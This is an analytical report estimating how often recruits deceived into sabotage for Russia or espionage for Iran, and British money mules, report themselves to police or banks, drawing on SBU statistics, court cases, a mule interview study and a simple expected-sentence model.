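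Ignorance is more believable among the Israelis in New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis were recruited via Telegram to spy for Iran*. Most of the people detained had thought they were answering real job offers, and still thought so after completing several tasks. One handler asked a young man to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it. Another wanted video of a hotel lobby. Such tasks give people little reason to call the police, and these cases probably provide no evidence of what the recruits would have done had they known who was directing them.

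The published cases contain one clear self-report, by someone who was never deceived about the sponsor. The others are a discovery in Rivne that can't yet be counted as a self-report, and several people who knew or suspected who the sponsor was and said nothing. Recruits who went to the police early may be missing from this record, since their cases may never reach a court or the news.

### What a screen name gives investigators

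Pavan could tell the police much more about his handler than most recruits could. He had met Slon, who appeared to be in his thirties, and had driven with him to the bus station in Donetsk. He had also sat with at least six other FSB officers in a hotel he could identify. But none of them had given him a name. Slon's fake Instagram profile used a photograph of a 20-year-old Donetsk teacher, who told Saito and colleagues that she knew nobody called Slon and had no idea anyone was using her picture.

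Two firms that trace cryptocurrency followed the payments from wallet addresses in the court documents back to a large wallet, which had processed more than $600 million in three years. One firm noticed that money left the connected wallets during Moscow business hours. The other found transfers from the large wallet to Garantex, an exchange under US and EU sanctions for its links with sanctioned Russian banks. Neither could identify the wallet's owner. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's Cybercrime Bureau, compared such evidence to a knife without fingerprints found at a crime scene.

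A recruit who has never met the handler can tell the authorities less. Polish investigators had 16 suspects from the network that took orders from "Andrii", along with seized money and evidence of months of activity. At a later verdict in the case, the judge could still describe the leader only as "an unidentified man calling himself Andriy", according to PAP's *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case*. One member who came forward early probably couldn't have led the police to him either.

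Investigators can sometimes identify the organisation without identifying the man directing the recruits. In the same network, prosecutors linked the defendants to the FSB's Fifth Department and learned that it paid from $5 for handing out leaflets to as much as $10,000 for an attempt to derail a train (Euromaidan Press' *Polish court convicts 14 Ukrainians, Belarusians, Russians of spying for Russia*). This information helps in court and in diplomacy, but it doesn't stop Andrii from opening another account.

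British police found another of these accounts on the phone of Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack in London for the Wagner Group. His handler had used the names Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, according to The Record's *British criminals convicted Wagner Group arson*. Undercover reporters posing as an Estonian job seeker had written to the same Privet Bot account, so the London case ties the account they contacted to a real attack. The reporters later asked the account for comment but had received no reply when OCCRP published.

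Much of the value of a self-report comes from the evidence on the recruit's phone. Prosecutors could check Pavan's drunken claim against his messages and wallet addresses, and the SBU found its evidence against the railway arsonist on his phone. A recruit who panics and deletes everything before going to the police brings them mainly his word. If he comes forward early with his messages intact, he may also give them the next target, a bag to collect, or the name of a friend who took the same job. Pavan had little of this to offer because Slon had hardly begun to give him work.

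A report can lead to an arrest when the person behind the screen name lives within reach of the police. In 2024 a court in Lublin sentenced a 26-year-old Ukrainian, Oleksandr D., to two years and eight months for using a social media account to press a local resident to photograph military vehicles bound for Ukraine. He had offered €15,000 and made threats (ABW's *Komunikat* (2024)). Showing someone the messages would have been enough to give the police a suspect they could arrest, though it isn't certain that the case began this way. Even if it did, the resident would only have reported an approach, as some Ukrainian teenagers have done.

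Intermediaries can be just as exposed when a recruit goes to the police. In the Bulgarian ring, Orlin Roussev took direction from an intermediary for Russian intelligence and passed tasks down to the others, usually through Dzhambazov, according to the sentencing remarks in *R v Roussev and others* (2025), published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. The three who said they hadn't known who was directing them couldn't have named anyone in Moscow. But they knew Dzhambazov personally, and naming him would have led the police to Roussev, whose phone held the ring's Telegram chats. Nobody gave the police that lead, and the judge credited the case to "extremely thorough and determined investigative work".

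Earl himself was an intermediary of this kind. The court heard that he never met the men he recruited and never left his bedroom, while he promised his handler thousands more recruits, according to Sky News' *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was groomed by Russian chatbot* (2025). (The headline's "chatbot" presumably comes from the name Privet Bot, since The Record describes a human operator behind the account.) To someone who knew him only through messages, Earl would have looked much like Slon or Andrii, but he lived in Britain, where police could arrest him and search his phone. A recruit usually can't tell which sort of person he is writing to, so he can't know before he reports whether police will be able to arrest that person or the account will just disappear.

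## How often do recruited saboteurs report themselves?

There seems to be no published figure for how often recruited saboteurs report themselves. Ukraine, Israel and Russia count the recruits they catch, and Ukrainian and Israeli officials also count reports from the public. None of their published totals separates out the recruits who turned themselves in.

### Ukraine's chatbot

The SBU opened a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" in December 2024, because Russian handlers do most of their recruiting on Telegram. Users tell the SBU which app the recruiter wrote on, what he wanted them to attack, and his phone number or nickname. In its launch notice, the SBU promised to keep reports confidential and warned that anyone over 14 can get up to ten years in prison for sabotage or terrorism. The notice doesn't cover what happens to someone who has already done a task and wants to stop.

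The SBU's spokesman counted more than 500 messages in the first few days, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days* (the headline is off by a factor of ten). The total had passed 5,000 by late April 2025. The SBU's annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), gives 13,398 messages for 2025, or about 1,100 a month. The latest total, from February 2026, is over 18,000, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026).

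The chatbot is part of a wider campaign of street advertising, television spots and talks in schools and universities, where officers hand out their own phone numbers. Olena Semykina, an adviser to the SBU's acting head, told LB.ua about a student in the Ternopil region who, a few days after one of these talks, told a juvenile police officer that a recruiter had contacted her. Semykina says the report prevented a crime and allowed the authorities to identify the handler.

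The SBU and the police also give awards to teenagers who report recruiters. They honoured two from Kryvyi Rih, and later four more from the Dnipropetrovsk and Cherkasy regions. One of the four, a 16-year-old from a town near the front, was offered quick money to burn mobile phone towers and a military depot. According to the SBU, he refused despite pressure and contacted the authorities immediately.

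According to the SBU, all six refused the recruiters, so they were reporting an approach and not themselves. Some accounts of this kind may be incomplete. A teenager who agreed to a task and changed their mind the next day has little reason to admit having agreed, and an agency may not ask if it wants to encourage others to come forward.

In August 2026 the SBU began a new phase of the campaign. Its announcement, *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, asks people to report an attempted recruitment "before a crime is committed". In April 2025, Semykina had told a forum in Kyiv that a minor or adult who agrees to carry out an enemy plan commits treason and risks 15 years or life in prison. That warning is unlikely to encourage someone who has already agreed to report themselves, so the chatbot probably receives few messages from people who openly admit to having done something.

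### Why reports and arrests don't make a rate

Comparing reports with arrests does not reliably show how often recruited saboteurs report themselves, because the reports are of recruitment attempts. When the chatbot had received 5,000 reports, the SBU had detained more than 600 people in a year and a half, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). Reports make up 89% of those two figures combined. For minors, the share is 22%, because about 50 had reported approaches by the end of May 2025, while the SBU had detained about 175 since the spring of 2024.

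Neither number is close to a self-report rate. The counts cover different periods, since the chatbot was less than five months old in April 2025 and the arrests went back eighteen months. They also come from different offices. Perepechko, in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*, attributes the figure of 50 minors to the juvenile police, whereas the SBU runs the chatbot. In December 2024, the SBU's spokesman said that recruiters mainly targeted children aged 12 to 14. If that was even roughly true, 50 is far too low, and many minors probably used the chatbot without anyone recording their age.

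Counts of reports are also unreliable because one person in Telegram job chats may receive several offers and report each of them, and many people may report the same recruiter. Some messages will be mistaken or irrelevant. The SBU doesn't say how many of the chatbot's messages were useful, but of the 73,659 emails it received from the public in 2025, it passed fewer than one in ten to its operational units.

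The annual report breaks down some 9,500 messages from the public by subject, though it is unclear which channels they came through. Almost 5,000 were about offers to commit arson, 496 about recruitment by Russia and 269 about offers to plant explosives. There is no category for people who wanted to confess to a task they had taken on. If any did, the SBU either filed their messages under "other", which has 3,328 messages, or counted them as people who had received an offer. The second seems quite likely, because a recruit who has photographed a railway junction and then gets scared can report the handler's nickname without mentioning the photographs.

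The arrest figures also combine recruits who knew from the start that they were working for Russia with recruits who never found out. Semykina described a retired soldier who thought he was working for the SBU and, when the real SBU detained him, couldn't accept that he had been working against his own country. The SBU says that it and the police uncovered dozens of attempts in 2026 in which handlers posed as Ukrainian officers, so he is unlikely to be the only one.

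Other recruits did want to get out. In the Odesa region, the SBU and the police detained six school pupils aged 13 to 15 who had burned soldiers' cars for money. When the pupils tried to stop, their handlers threatened and blackmailed them, according to the SBU. They are closer than most to the recruits this question is about, but the national total doesn't distinguish them from recruits who were willing to continue. A recruit who turns himself in may also be arrested, as Laken Pavan was in Poland. If the SBU treats such people the same way, the comparison wrongly counts some self-reporters as detainees.

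The chatbot's total rules out little about how often recruits report themselves. Suppose that 100 of the first 700 people detained had discovered the truth before their arrest and said nothing, leaving aside silent recruits who were never caught. If 5 other recruits made the same discovery and turned themselves in, the self-report rate was about 5%. If 100 did, it was 50%. But even 100 messages are less than 1% of what the chatbot received in 2025, so the difference could easily be lost among the reports of ordinary approaches.

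### Plots stopped in time

Figures on foiled attacks are a little more informative, because a recruit who goes to the SBU before doing the task normally prevents the attack. The SBU recorded 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2025 and says it stopped 262 of them (30%) at the preparation stage. By early August 2026, it had recorded over 300 more and prevented 84 (at most 28%).

If the SBU counts a plot as prevented whenever a recruit reveals it, then recruits who reported themselves beforehand can account for at most about three in ten recorded incidents. The true share must be much smaller, because surveillance, tip-offs from the public and reports from people whom recruiters approached also prevent attacks. The examples of prevented attacks in the SBU's annual report generally end with officers detaining the suspect, and none describes a recruit who had come forward.

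This ceiling applies to all incidents, and the self-report rate among recruits who learned the truth could be higher. The 870 incidents include some carried out by people who always knew who directed them and some by people who never learned. If only half of the incidents involved a recruit who discovered the truth in time, and if recruits themselves reported every plot that was prevented, the rate would be 60%. It is also uncertain whether the SBU counts self-reported plots among the 870. The public sent it several thousand messages about offers of arson, most of which obviously were not counted as incidents. A recruit's confession about a task nobody had started might not have been counted either.

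The 2026 figures also give some idea of how many silent recruits get caught. The SBU says that it and the police solved 249 of the more than 300 cases and prevented 84. Those numbers add up to 333, so they may be separate groups that together cover nearly all the cases. If the prevented cases are instead part of the 249, about a fifth of the cases remain unsolved. Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU launches new campaign against Russian recruitment of Ukrainians* reports 249 cases "uncovered" and 84 prevented, which doesn't make clear whether the two groups overlap.

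People who commit arson or bombings in Ukraine are likely to be caught. The SBU's spokesman claimed in December 2024 that the authorities had found the arsonist or bomber in every case. This sounds as much like a warning to teenagers as a statistic, and police can solve a case without catching everyone involved. Recruits who only take photographs probably escape much more often.

### How court records mislead

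Court records look like a better source, because a judgment often explains how the case began. A researcher could collect a few hundred judgments and count the defendants who went to the police unprompted. But self-reporters and silent recruits have different chances of ending up in court.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 recruits who all discover who directs them, 200 (20%) turn themselves in, and prosecutors charge 60 (30%) of those. The other 800 keep quiet, but police catch 480 (60%) of them, and prosecutors charge everyone caught. Of the 540 defendants, only 60 (11%) reported themselves. A researcher who relied on court judgments would therefore put the self-report rate at little more than half its real value.

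In general, if r is the self-report rate, p the share of self-reporters who are prosecuted and c the share of silent recruits who are caught and prosecuted, then:

share of defendants who reported themselves = (r × p) / (r × p + (1 − r) × c)

The error can be much larger than in the example and can go in either direction. In each row below, 200 of the 1,000 recruits turn themselves in, so the true rate is always 20%.

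| Self-reporters prosecuted | Silent recruits caught | Defendants | Self-reporters among defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 540 | 60 (11%) |
| 5% | 60% | 490 | 10 (2%) |
| 30% | 10% | 140 | 60 (43%) |

The middle row describes a country that lets most self-reporters go, perhaps because it prefers to use them as witnesses, so almost none appear in court as defendants. In the last row, the police rarely catch anyone, so self-reporters make up a large part of the few people they can charge. Germany, where the authorities seldom identify who was behind suspected sabotage, might resemble the last row. Ukraine, where police solve a high share of cases, is probably closer to one of the first two rows, although nothing published shows how often Ukrainian prosecutors charge recruits who came forward.

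The same formula can be reversed to estimate the true rate of self-reporting from the share of defendants who reported themselves. If that share were 1 in 100 and silent recruits were twice as likely as self-reporters to end up in court, the true rate would be about 2%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be about 9%, and if they were thirty times as likely, about 23%. The scarcity of self-reporters among published cases is therefore weaker evidence that recruits stay silent than it seems. How much weaker depends on how lenient prosecutors are, which is hard to measure because they seldom announce the cases they drop.

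Cases also reach court slowly and at an uneven pace. Perepechko reports that about a quarter of the people the SBU had detained by mid-2025 were minors, but that no case involving a minor had yet come to trial. Any count of judgments from that period would have missed them. The number of sabotage cases the SBU's investigators sent to court rose from 25 in 2024 to 112 in 2025, and the number of terrorism cases from 11 to 85. The combined total rose more than fivefold, while recorded incidents grew by about a third. The results of a study of the 2025 defendants would therefore depend on the investigators' pace as well as the recruits' behaviour.

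### Israel and Russia

Israel's published figures have the same defects, although the country should offer a cleaner comparison. It is small, has one domestic security service in charge, and has steadily brought cases against people whom Iran recruited online.

According to i24NEWS's *More than 100 Israelis report Iranian recruitment attempts*, published in November 2024, over a hundred citizens had recently reported suspicious contacts. Most of the reports concerned online profiles that the security agencies already knew about. These were again reports of approaches, and the known profiles suggest that a few handlers can generate many reports by writing to a great many people.

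The Shin Bet's annual report for 2025 counts 25 Israelis and foreign residents indicted for spying for Iran and 120 spying incidents thwarted, according to The Jerusalem Post. If more than a few recruits reported themselves, the gap between those figures probably includes some whom prosecutors never charged. But the gap could have many other explanations. For example, one defendant may account for several incidents, and the Shin Bet may have stopped some contacts with a phone call before there was anything to prosecute.

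It is also unclear how the totals fit together. The Jerusalem Post reports a 400% rise in Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies between 2024 and 2025, while Israel Hayom (2025) reports a 200% rise in the Shin Bet's prevention of espionage over the same years. These are probably different measures, and neither outlet defines its own precisely enough to calculate a rate. By July 2026 prosecutors had filed indictments in more than 60 cases, according to Israel National News, but a case can have several defendants.

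The number of silent recruits is also uncertain. Israeli police had investigated an estimated 40 to 50 suspects in over 20 cases in about a year and a half, and believed more were at large (Fox News' *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies*). According to The Cipher Brief, the authorities noticed one cell only after it had spied for about two years, when its members moved on from military sites to watching a senior officer they had orders to kill. If they had kept to military sites, they might still be missing from the figures. A self-reporting rate calculated soon after a wave of recruitment would leave out recruits who are still undetected, and so would be too high.

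Russia also publishes arrest figures, for people it says Ukraine recruited. The FSB claimed in July 2026 to have detained 46 users of a single dating bot, aged 12 to 22, for attacks on Ukrainian orders over the previous year (Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage* (2026)). By October the total was 56, according to UA.News' *The FSB reported that Russian teenagers were being recruited*. The FSB says some handlers had posed as its officers, so some of these recruits may have thought they were helping the Russian state. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and the FSB doesn't say how many recruits reported themselves before it found them.

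### What range the figures allow

The evidence above barely narrows the self-report rate, which could be 1% or 40%. The Ukrainian figures on prevented attacks do make it hard to believe that most recruits who learn the truth before the task turn themselves in, unless very few learn it that early.

The rate still seems more likely to be below 20% than above it. The SBU wants more people to come forward and publicises those who do, so it would have good reason to publicise a young recruit who accepted a job, understood whom it served and went to the police in time. But the teenagers it has honoured had all refused. The SBU may not want to be seen rewarding anyone who first said yes, or may want to protect recruits who are still in touch with their handlers. Both explanations are plausible enough that the absence of such cases should lower the estimate only a little.

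## How often do money mules report themselves to a bank or the police?

Most figures on recruited saboteurs come from the agencies that arrest them. Money mules are better documented in one respect, because Jeffreson and colleagues asked some of them what they had done and how it ended.

The researchers, from the polling company Ipsos UK, ran an online survey in two waves between December 2024 and May 2025. They emailed 150,000 members of a research panel and advertised on social media. Of the 208 people who completed the survey, 99 said that in the past five years they had moved money for someone else or lent out an account. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules and 11 professionals who deal with mules (five from support organisations, four from law enforcement and two from banks).

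Nobody knows the make-up of Britain's money mules, so the 99 surveyed may not be typical. The published results also don't show how many of the 99 had reported themselves, so only the nine interviews can be used to count self-reports.

### The nine interviews

Jeffreson and colleagues published a short portrait of each of their nine interviewees under an invented name. None of them knew they were money muling when they agreed to help.

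| Interviewee | First clear sign of trouble | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Recognised her job in the study's own survey | Called the fraud hotline, her bank and the police |
| Kathryn | Couldn't withdraw £40,000 she had put in | Called the fraud hotline and the police |
| Leanne | Saw on her partner's laptop that money was going to a gang | Escaped from him, then called her bank |
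| Josh | The stock he was meant to distribute never arrived | Backed out, then called the police |
| Harry | The recruiter blocked him | Told nobody, and his bank closed the account |
| Rachel | Bank staff noticed a name that didn't match | Confronted the recruiter and watched her account |
| Andrea | Her bank froze her account | Gave the police a statement after they contacted her |
| Claire | None at the time | The requests stopped |
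| Suzanne | None at the time | The requests stopped |

Four of the nine contacted a bank, the police or Action Fraud, which was then the national fraud hotline. They did so in very different circumstances.

Linda had taken a job as a translator at £10 an hour. She also received payments of £50 to £60 from supposed clients, kept a 3% commission and forwarded the rest to her manager. Six days after starting, she filled in the survey and recognised her situation in the questions. She and her husband decided to get help, but she couldn't reach her bank that evening. The next morning she tried Citizens Advice, a general advice charity, which suggested an employment advice service. That service sent her to Action Fraud, which told her to call her bank and the police.

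Linda's case is the closest the study comes to testing what learning the truth does by itself, because as far as her portrait shows, nobody had cheated or threatened her when she started looking for help. But the researchers found most of their interviewees through the same survey, and about half of its 208 respondents either had never heard of money muling or didn't know what it meant. Other mules may have recognised themselves in the questions too. If ten of them did and kept quiet, Linda would be the only one of eleven who sought help.

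She also had to be unusually persistent. Someone who tried to report themselves but gave up after the first unhelpful phone call would probably not appear in any record of self-reports.

Josh had been out of work for a long time when he accepted a job distributing stock. Within 24 hours he received money and instructions to send it abroad, but no stock. He was at the post office filling in the transfer form when he asked his parents for advice. They urged him not to send the money, and he didn't. The recruiters, who had a copy of his passport, reminded him that they knew where he lived, and he called the police. Suspicion and his parents' advice made him stop, but he seems to have reported only because of the threat.

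Kathryn believed she was doing digital marketing. She bought products on a company's website with money the company paid into her cryptocurrency account, and later took out a £40,000 loan and put that in as well. When she couldn't withdraw the money, she called Action Fraud and then the police, who declined to investigate because the case involved foreign nationals. She reported the theft as its victim, and nothing in her portrait suggests that she thought she had anything to confess.

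Leanne's abusive partner told her to move money through her account, then kept using the account without her knowledge. After she found out where the money went, she could do little until he left the door unlocked one day and she fled to her mother's house. Her stepfather helped her call the bank. Her report was part of getting away from her partner, and her earlier silence is almost no evidence of what she would have done if she had been free to act.

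Harry is the clearest case of someone who suspected and said nothing. He opened a bank account for a recruiter he had met through a rapper on Snapchat, and watched money pass through it but received none. He began to feel that something was wrong when the recruiter blocked him. Then his bank emailed to say it was closing the account, and he was too ashamed to tell anyone. His portrait doesn't give the time between the block and the email, so he may have had anywhere from hours to weeks to report himself.

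The other four cases are harder to use as evidence. Rachel's bank pointed out the mismatched name and advised her to look out for further transactions, but there were none. Andrea, a legal adviser, had moved £300,000 as a favour for a colleague and found out only when her bank and the police acted. Claire kept £2,000 from each of two or three transfers for a friend's contact, Suzanne kept £500 from a single transfer for a friend, and neither heard any more about it.

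Four of the nine interviewees (44%) reported themselves. The self-report rate leaves out Andrea, who learned the truth by being caught, and Claire and Suzanne, who apparently discovered nothing at the time. That makes the rate four of five (80%), or four of six (67%) if Rachel is included.

### Why the true rate is probably much lower

Nine people are too few to estimate a rate for money mules in general. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, four out of nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

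The interviewees were also far from a random sample. The researchers excluded anyone under 18, anyone still moving money and anyone facing prosecution for it. The exclusions made ethical sense, but the last two probably removed far more silent mules than self-reporters. A mule who says nothing may well keep moving money until the bank or the police step in, and would have been excluded both while still active and while facing prosecution.

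The people who volunteered may have been unusually willing to report as well. The researchers approached 159 people, of whom 73 responded, 41 were screened, 12 were eligible and nine gave interviews. The researchers offered a £30 donation to charity instead of cash, which they thought worked well with unwitting mules because those mules wanted to warn others. Someone who gives up an hour to warn strangers is probably more likely than most to have called the police. A few of those approached worried that the topic was sensitive or that the government funded the research, and such people seem less likely to have gone to the authorities.

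Two of the four self-reports are also doubtful as evidence of how recruits respond to the truth, because Kathryn reported as a victim and Leanne had to escape first. That leaves Linda and Josh, who reported themselves, to compare with Harry and perhaps Rachel, who did not.

Still, selection would have to be strong to produce this result from a very low rate. If only 10% of mules who discover the truth report themselves, self-reporters would have to be 36 times as likely as silent mules to be interviewed for four out of five to be the expected result. If the true rate is 30%, they would have to be about nine times as likely. Chance could explain much of the result in a group of five, so neither figure is a firm test. But the interviews make it somewhat hard to believe that unwitting mules who realise what they have joined almost never tell anyone.

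They provide no evidence about witting mules, because the researchers found none to interview.

### Signs of silence

The survey gives a rough upper limit on reports to the police. Of the 99 mules, 8% said the police had spoken to them without arresting or charging them, and 3% said they had been arrested or charged. So at most about 11 people had contact with the police that they counted as a consequence of moving money. If that group includes everyone who reported themselves to the police, at most one in nine of the 99 did so. The real number is probably much smaller, because the police will have started some of these conversations.

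This limit applies to all 99 mules, many of whom may never have discovered anything. Anxiety or guilt, which 31% of them reported, is a weak sign of discovery. If these are roughly the people who realised that something was wrong, at most about a third of them had any contact with the police. Some people will have realised without feeling guilty, which would lower this figure. The survey provides no similar limit for reports to banks, and two of the four interviewees who reported themselves, Linda and Leanne, called their banks first or tried to.

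Thirty percent of mules said that nothing happened as a result. Most of these 30 people probably told neither their bank nor the police, because a bank that learns of a suspicious transfer will usually do something the customer notices, such as the temporary freeze that left Linda unable to pay her bills. But some will have been like Claire and Suzanne, who had no clear reason at the time to think there was anything to report. The 30% figure therefore shows that many mules leave without reporting, but it is much weaker evidence of how many knew enough to report.

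Support organisations told Jeffreson and colleagues that most of their mule cases came from banks, the police and other professionals, and that few people referred themselves. This is not strong evidence that mules rarely report themselves, because a mule can call the bank unprompted and then be referred by the bank to a charity, which would record a professional referral. The organisations' impressions also rest on small numbers, as one regional organisation had handled only a few mule cases in about two years.

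The best example of a mule who knew about the crime and stayed silent comes from one of these organisations. A bank referred a romance fraud victim who had moved money for someone they believed was a romantic partner. The bank warned the victim that they were becoming an accessory to crime, but they continued. The support worker then had to stop helping, because the organisation supports victims and now regarded the person as a perpetrator.

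The bank's warning described almost exactly what the romance-fraud victim was doing, and the bank had no obvious reason to lie. Yet the victim didn't stop or, as far as the account shows, report themselves. Kathryn also carried on after a warning from her bank, but that warning was about an investment, and she thought she had a job. Her supposed colleagues in a WhatsApp group reassured her. She may not have believed the bank, whereas the romance-fraud victim seems to have understood the warning but valued the relationship more.

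### How banks find mule accounts

Published research on mule accounts at Lloyds Bank can't show how many customers came forward, because the data don't include how the bank found the accounts. In *Following the Fraud*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Westmore and Owen (2025) analysed £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules at Lloyds over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. The bank, whose parent group funded the research, supplied the type and destination of each payment, along with the ages of the account and its holder.

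They do show how little time a mule has to report before the money is gone. Of the value that came into these accounts, nearly 28% left within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. Mules don't always make these transfers themselves, and some, like Harry, give the recruiter access to the account. But even a mule who becomes suspicious overnight and calls the bank the next morning will usually be calling after most of the money has left.

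Josh and Linda are unusual in this respect. Josh had to go to a post office, which gave him time to ask his parents, and Linda collected small payments until she had £160 or £170 to send on. Most of the accounts in the Lloyds data had been open for more than a year, so many of the mules were probably ordinary customers with an established account to lose.

A mule may have days or weeks after the transfer to come forward before anyone asks questions, because the bank may not notice until long after the money has left. *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that some firms monitored mainly outgoing payments, which could delay detection until the money had gone. Some also responded slowly to alerts from the bank that had sent the money.

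The FCA describes firms catching mules through checks on new customers, transaction monitoring, a shared fraud database and alerts from other firms. It doesn't discuss customers who report themselves. This is only weak evidence that self-reports aren't an important source of cases for banks, because the FCA was examining the banks' own controls and had no particular reason to ask about self-reports.

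According to the FCA, banks and payment firms recorded more than 39,000 mule-linked accounts in 2022 in the shared database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. The published total doesn't show how many of these cases began with a call from the account holder. If 2% did, there would have been nearly 800 self-reports that year.

The database may also miss people who came forward. Cifas recorded 17% fewer filings in the first half of 2025, mostly because fewer cases involved people under 30, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. Analysts attributed the fall to guidance that encourages firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully, and doubted that muling had declined. A bank might now decide not to file a report on a frightened 19-year-old who calls and explains everything. If so, counting self-reporters in the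 database would understate their number, much as counting them among defendants can.

### Ordinary fraud victims as a comparison

If many victims of ordinary fraud don't go to the police, even though they usually have nothing to confess, mules who understand what they have done probably go even less often.

Britain's statistics office, the ONS, estimates from its survey for the year to March 2025 that there were 4.2 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences in the same year, about 7% of that estimate. The percentage is only a rough guide to reporting, because the survey covers crimes from a slightly different period and the two counts differ in coverage. The news article *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million* cites a more direct ONS figure, that victims reported one in eight frauds to the police or Action Fraud.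 The Police Foundation, a policing think tank, puts the share at less than a third. Both can be true, but one in eight is probably the better guide because it is more exact and closer to the recorded total.

The comparison suits the self-report rate quite well, because people who tell an interviewer they were defrauded have already discovered the fraud. Like the self-report rate, the figure of about 12% therefore covers only people who know they were deceived.

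People's predictions of their own behavior are a much worse guide. In *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 American adults in September 2025, and 89% said they would report a fraud if they lost money to one, as did 85% of those who had recently lost money. Some of the gap between these answers and the British figures comes from the definition of reporting, since 78% of the Americans who would report said they would tell their bank or another financial institution and only 55% said the local police. But the researchers also note that actual reporting rates are thought to be low. A survey that asked potential mules whether they would turn themselves in would probably overstate the true rate at least as badly.

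Mules probably report themselves less often than victims report their losses, because a victim who reports may get their money back, while a mule may lose an account and risks prosecution. Among the Americans who said they wouldn't report a loss, about half thought that reporting wouldn't help them recover the money. Most mules have no loss to recover, though Kathryn, who called the police, did have one.

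Many ordinary frauds are too minor to report, which weakens the argument. Of the 3 million incidents in the ONS survey that involved a loss, 70% cost the victim less than £250, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million. In 79% of all the frauds, the victim had no contact with the offender. A mule who is holding a stranger's money and getting threats from the recruiter has much more reason to call the police than someone whose bank has already refunded a £60 card payment. Such a mule may be more likely to report than the average fraud victim, despite being partly guilty.

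The one-in-eight figure is also a poor guide to how often people report to banks. The 2.1 million full refunds equal half of all the estimated frauds, and the victim's bank presumably knew about most of these cases, either because the victim called or because the bank spotted the fraud first. Banks may therefore hear from several times as many victims as the police do. Mules have less to gain than victims from calling a bank, but some will still find it easier than calling the police, as Leanne's family did.

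Some mules may be counted among the victims who reported fraud. About 60% of the 99 mules in the Home Office survey said they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. A mule who calls the Action Fraud hotline about a fake employer may describe the unpaid wages but leave out the transfers. Action Fraud would then record the fraud without learning that the caller had moved money for someone else.

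A reasonable guess is that between 5% and 25% of British money mules who discover what they are doing tell a bank or the police before anyone catches them, and that only a minority of these go to the police first. The rate is probably higher for unwitting mules who learn the truth suddenly and have little to hide, and could be a third or more among people like Linda. It is probably close to zero among those who have ignored several warnings. The guess relies heavily on data from fraud victims and 99 survey respondents, and one bank's count of how its mule cases began could easily prove it wrong.

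## What makes a deceived recruit report or stay silent?

A recruit who has worked out what he joined can compare two costs. If he stays silent, he may never pay anything, or the police may catch him and he may get a long sentence. If he reports himself, he will probably get a shorter sentence, but he is much more likely to get one. On this simple view, reporting pays when:

chance of capture × cost of capture > cost of reporting

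Suppose a recruit faces ten years in prison if the police catch him and 20 months if he confesses first. Laken Pavan got 20 months, and ten years has been Poland's minimum sentence for sabotage on behalf of a foreign intelligence service since October 2023 (Burczaniuk 2024, *Przestępstwo szpiegostwa po nowemu*). If the chance of capture is 40%, staying silent means an expected four years in prison, so reporting is better, but at 10% it means only one year, so silence is better. The two options are equal at about 17% (20 months divided by 120).

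This break-even point depends on the ratio between the two sentences. If courts doubled both, it would stay at 17%. Burczaniuk found only three sentences longer than three years in 13 Polish espionage judgments from before the 2023 reform. For a recruit facing three years, confessing in return for a 20-month sentence reduces expected prison time only if the chance of capture is above 56%. The reform raised the minimum sentence for basic espionage to five years, which lowers the break-even point to 33%. Harsher penalties can therefore make reporting more attractive, as long as courts stay lenient with people who come forward.

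All this assumes that the recruit knows the sentences and his chance of capture. The drafters of the Polish reform argued that professional spies usually study the penalties in different countries before deciding where to take risks. A teenager who photographs trains for $50 probably hasn't looked up either sentence, and he can only guess at the chance of capture. That chance differs a lot between countries. Ukrainian police say they solve most of the sabotage cases they record, whereas German authorities seldom identify anyone. On the rule alone, self-reports should be more common in Ukraine, but no published figures can be used to test this.

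Psychologists have also found in many experiments that people tend to prefer a gamble to a sure loss of about the same expected size. Most of these experiments involved money, so the finding may not carry over to prison. If it does, many recruits would turn themselves in only if their chance of capture were well above 17%.

But working with others, as most of the perpetrators ICCT studied did, gives a recruit more reason to report. Suppose the police have a 10% chance of finding two friends by themselves, and each friend thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will talk. The chance of capture is then 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), so each would do better to report. A recruit who notices his friend getting nervous has a reason to go to the police regardless of who the sponsor is.

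### What the rule leaves out

Threats can make both reporting and staying silent riskier. dev.ua's *Recruiting, beating, blackmailing* relays a summary of an investigation by the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne into Telegram chats that recruit teenagers. Video from the investigation shows children being kicked and made to kneel and apologise to the chat's "admins". Recruits who refused a task were threatened with weapons and told that compromising material about them would be sent to the SBU. The youngest recruit was 11.

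The handler's threat to expose the recruit to the SBU works only while the recruit expects the SBU to treat him as a criminal. Once he has told the SBU himself, the handler has nothing left to reveal. A believable promise of leniency would therefore remove this threat, though it would do nothing about the beatings.

British mules have had similar experiences. A support worker told Jeffreson and colleagues about a young man who had lost his bank account and was no longer useful as a mule. When he refused to do other work for the criminals, they stabbed him, and his mother decided to leave the area. Another mule, who had gone to the police, got advice on how to return money to a recruiter so that the threats would die down. Such help directly reduces the danger of reporting, and it probably matters more to a frightened recruit than a few months off a sentence he may never receive.

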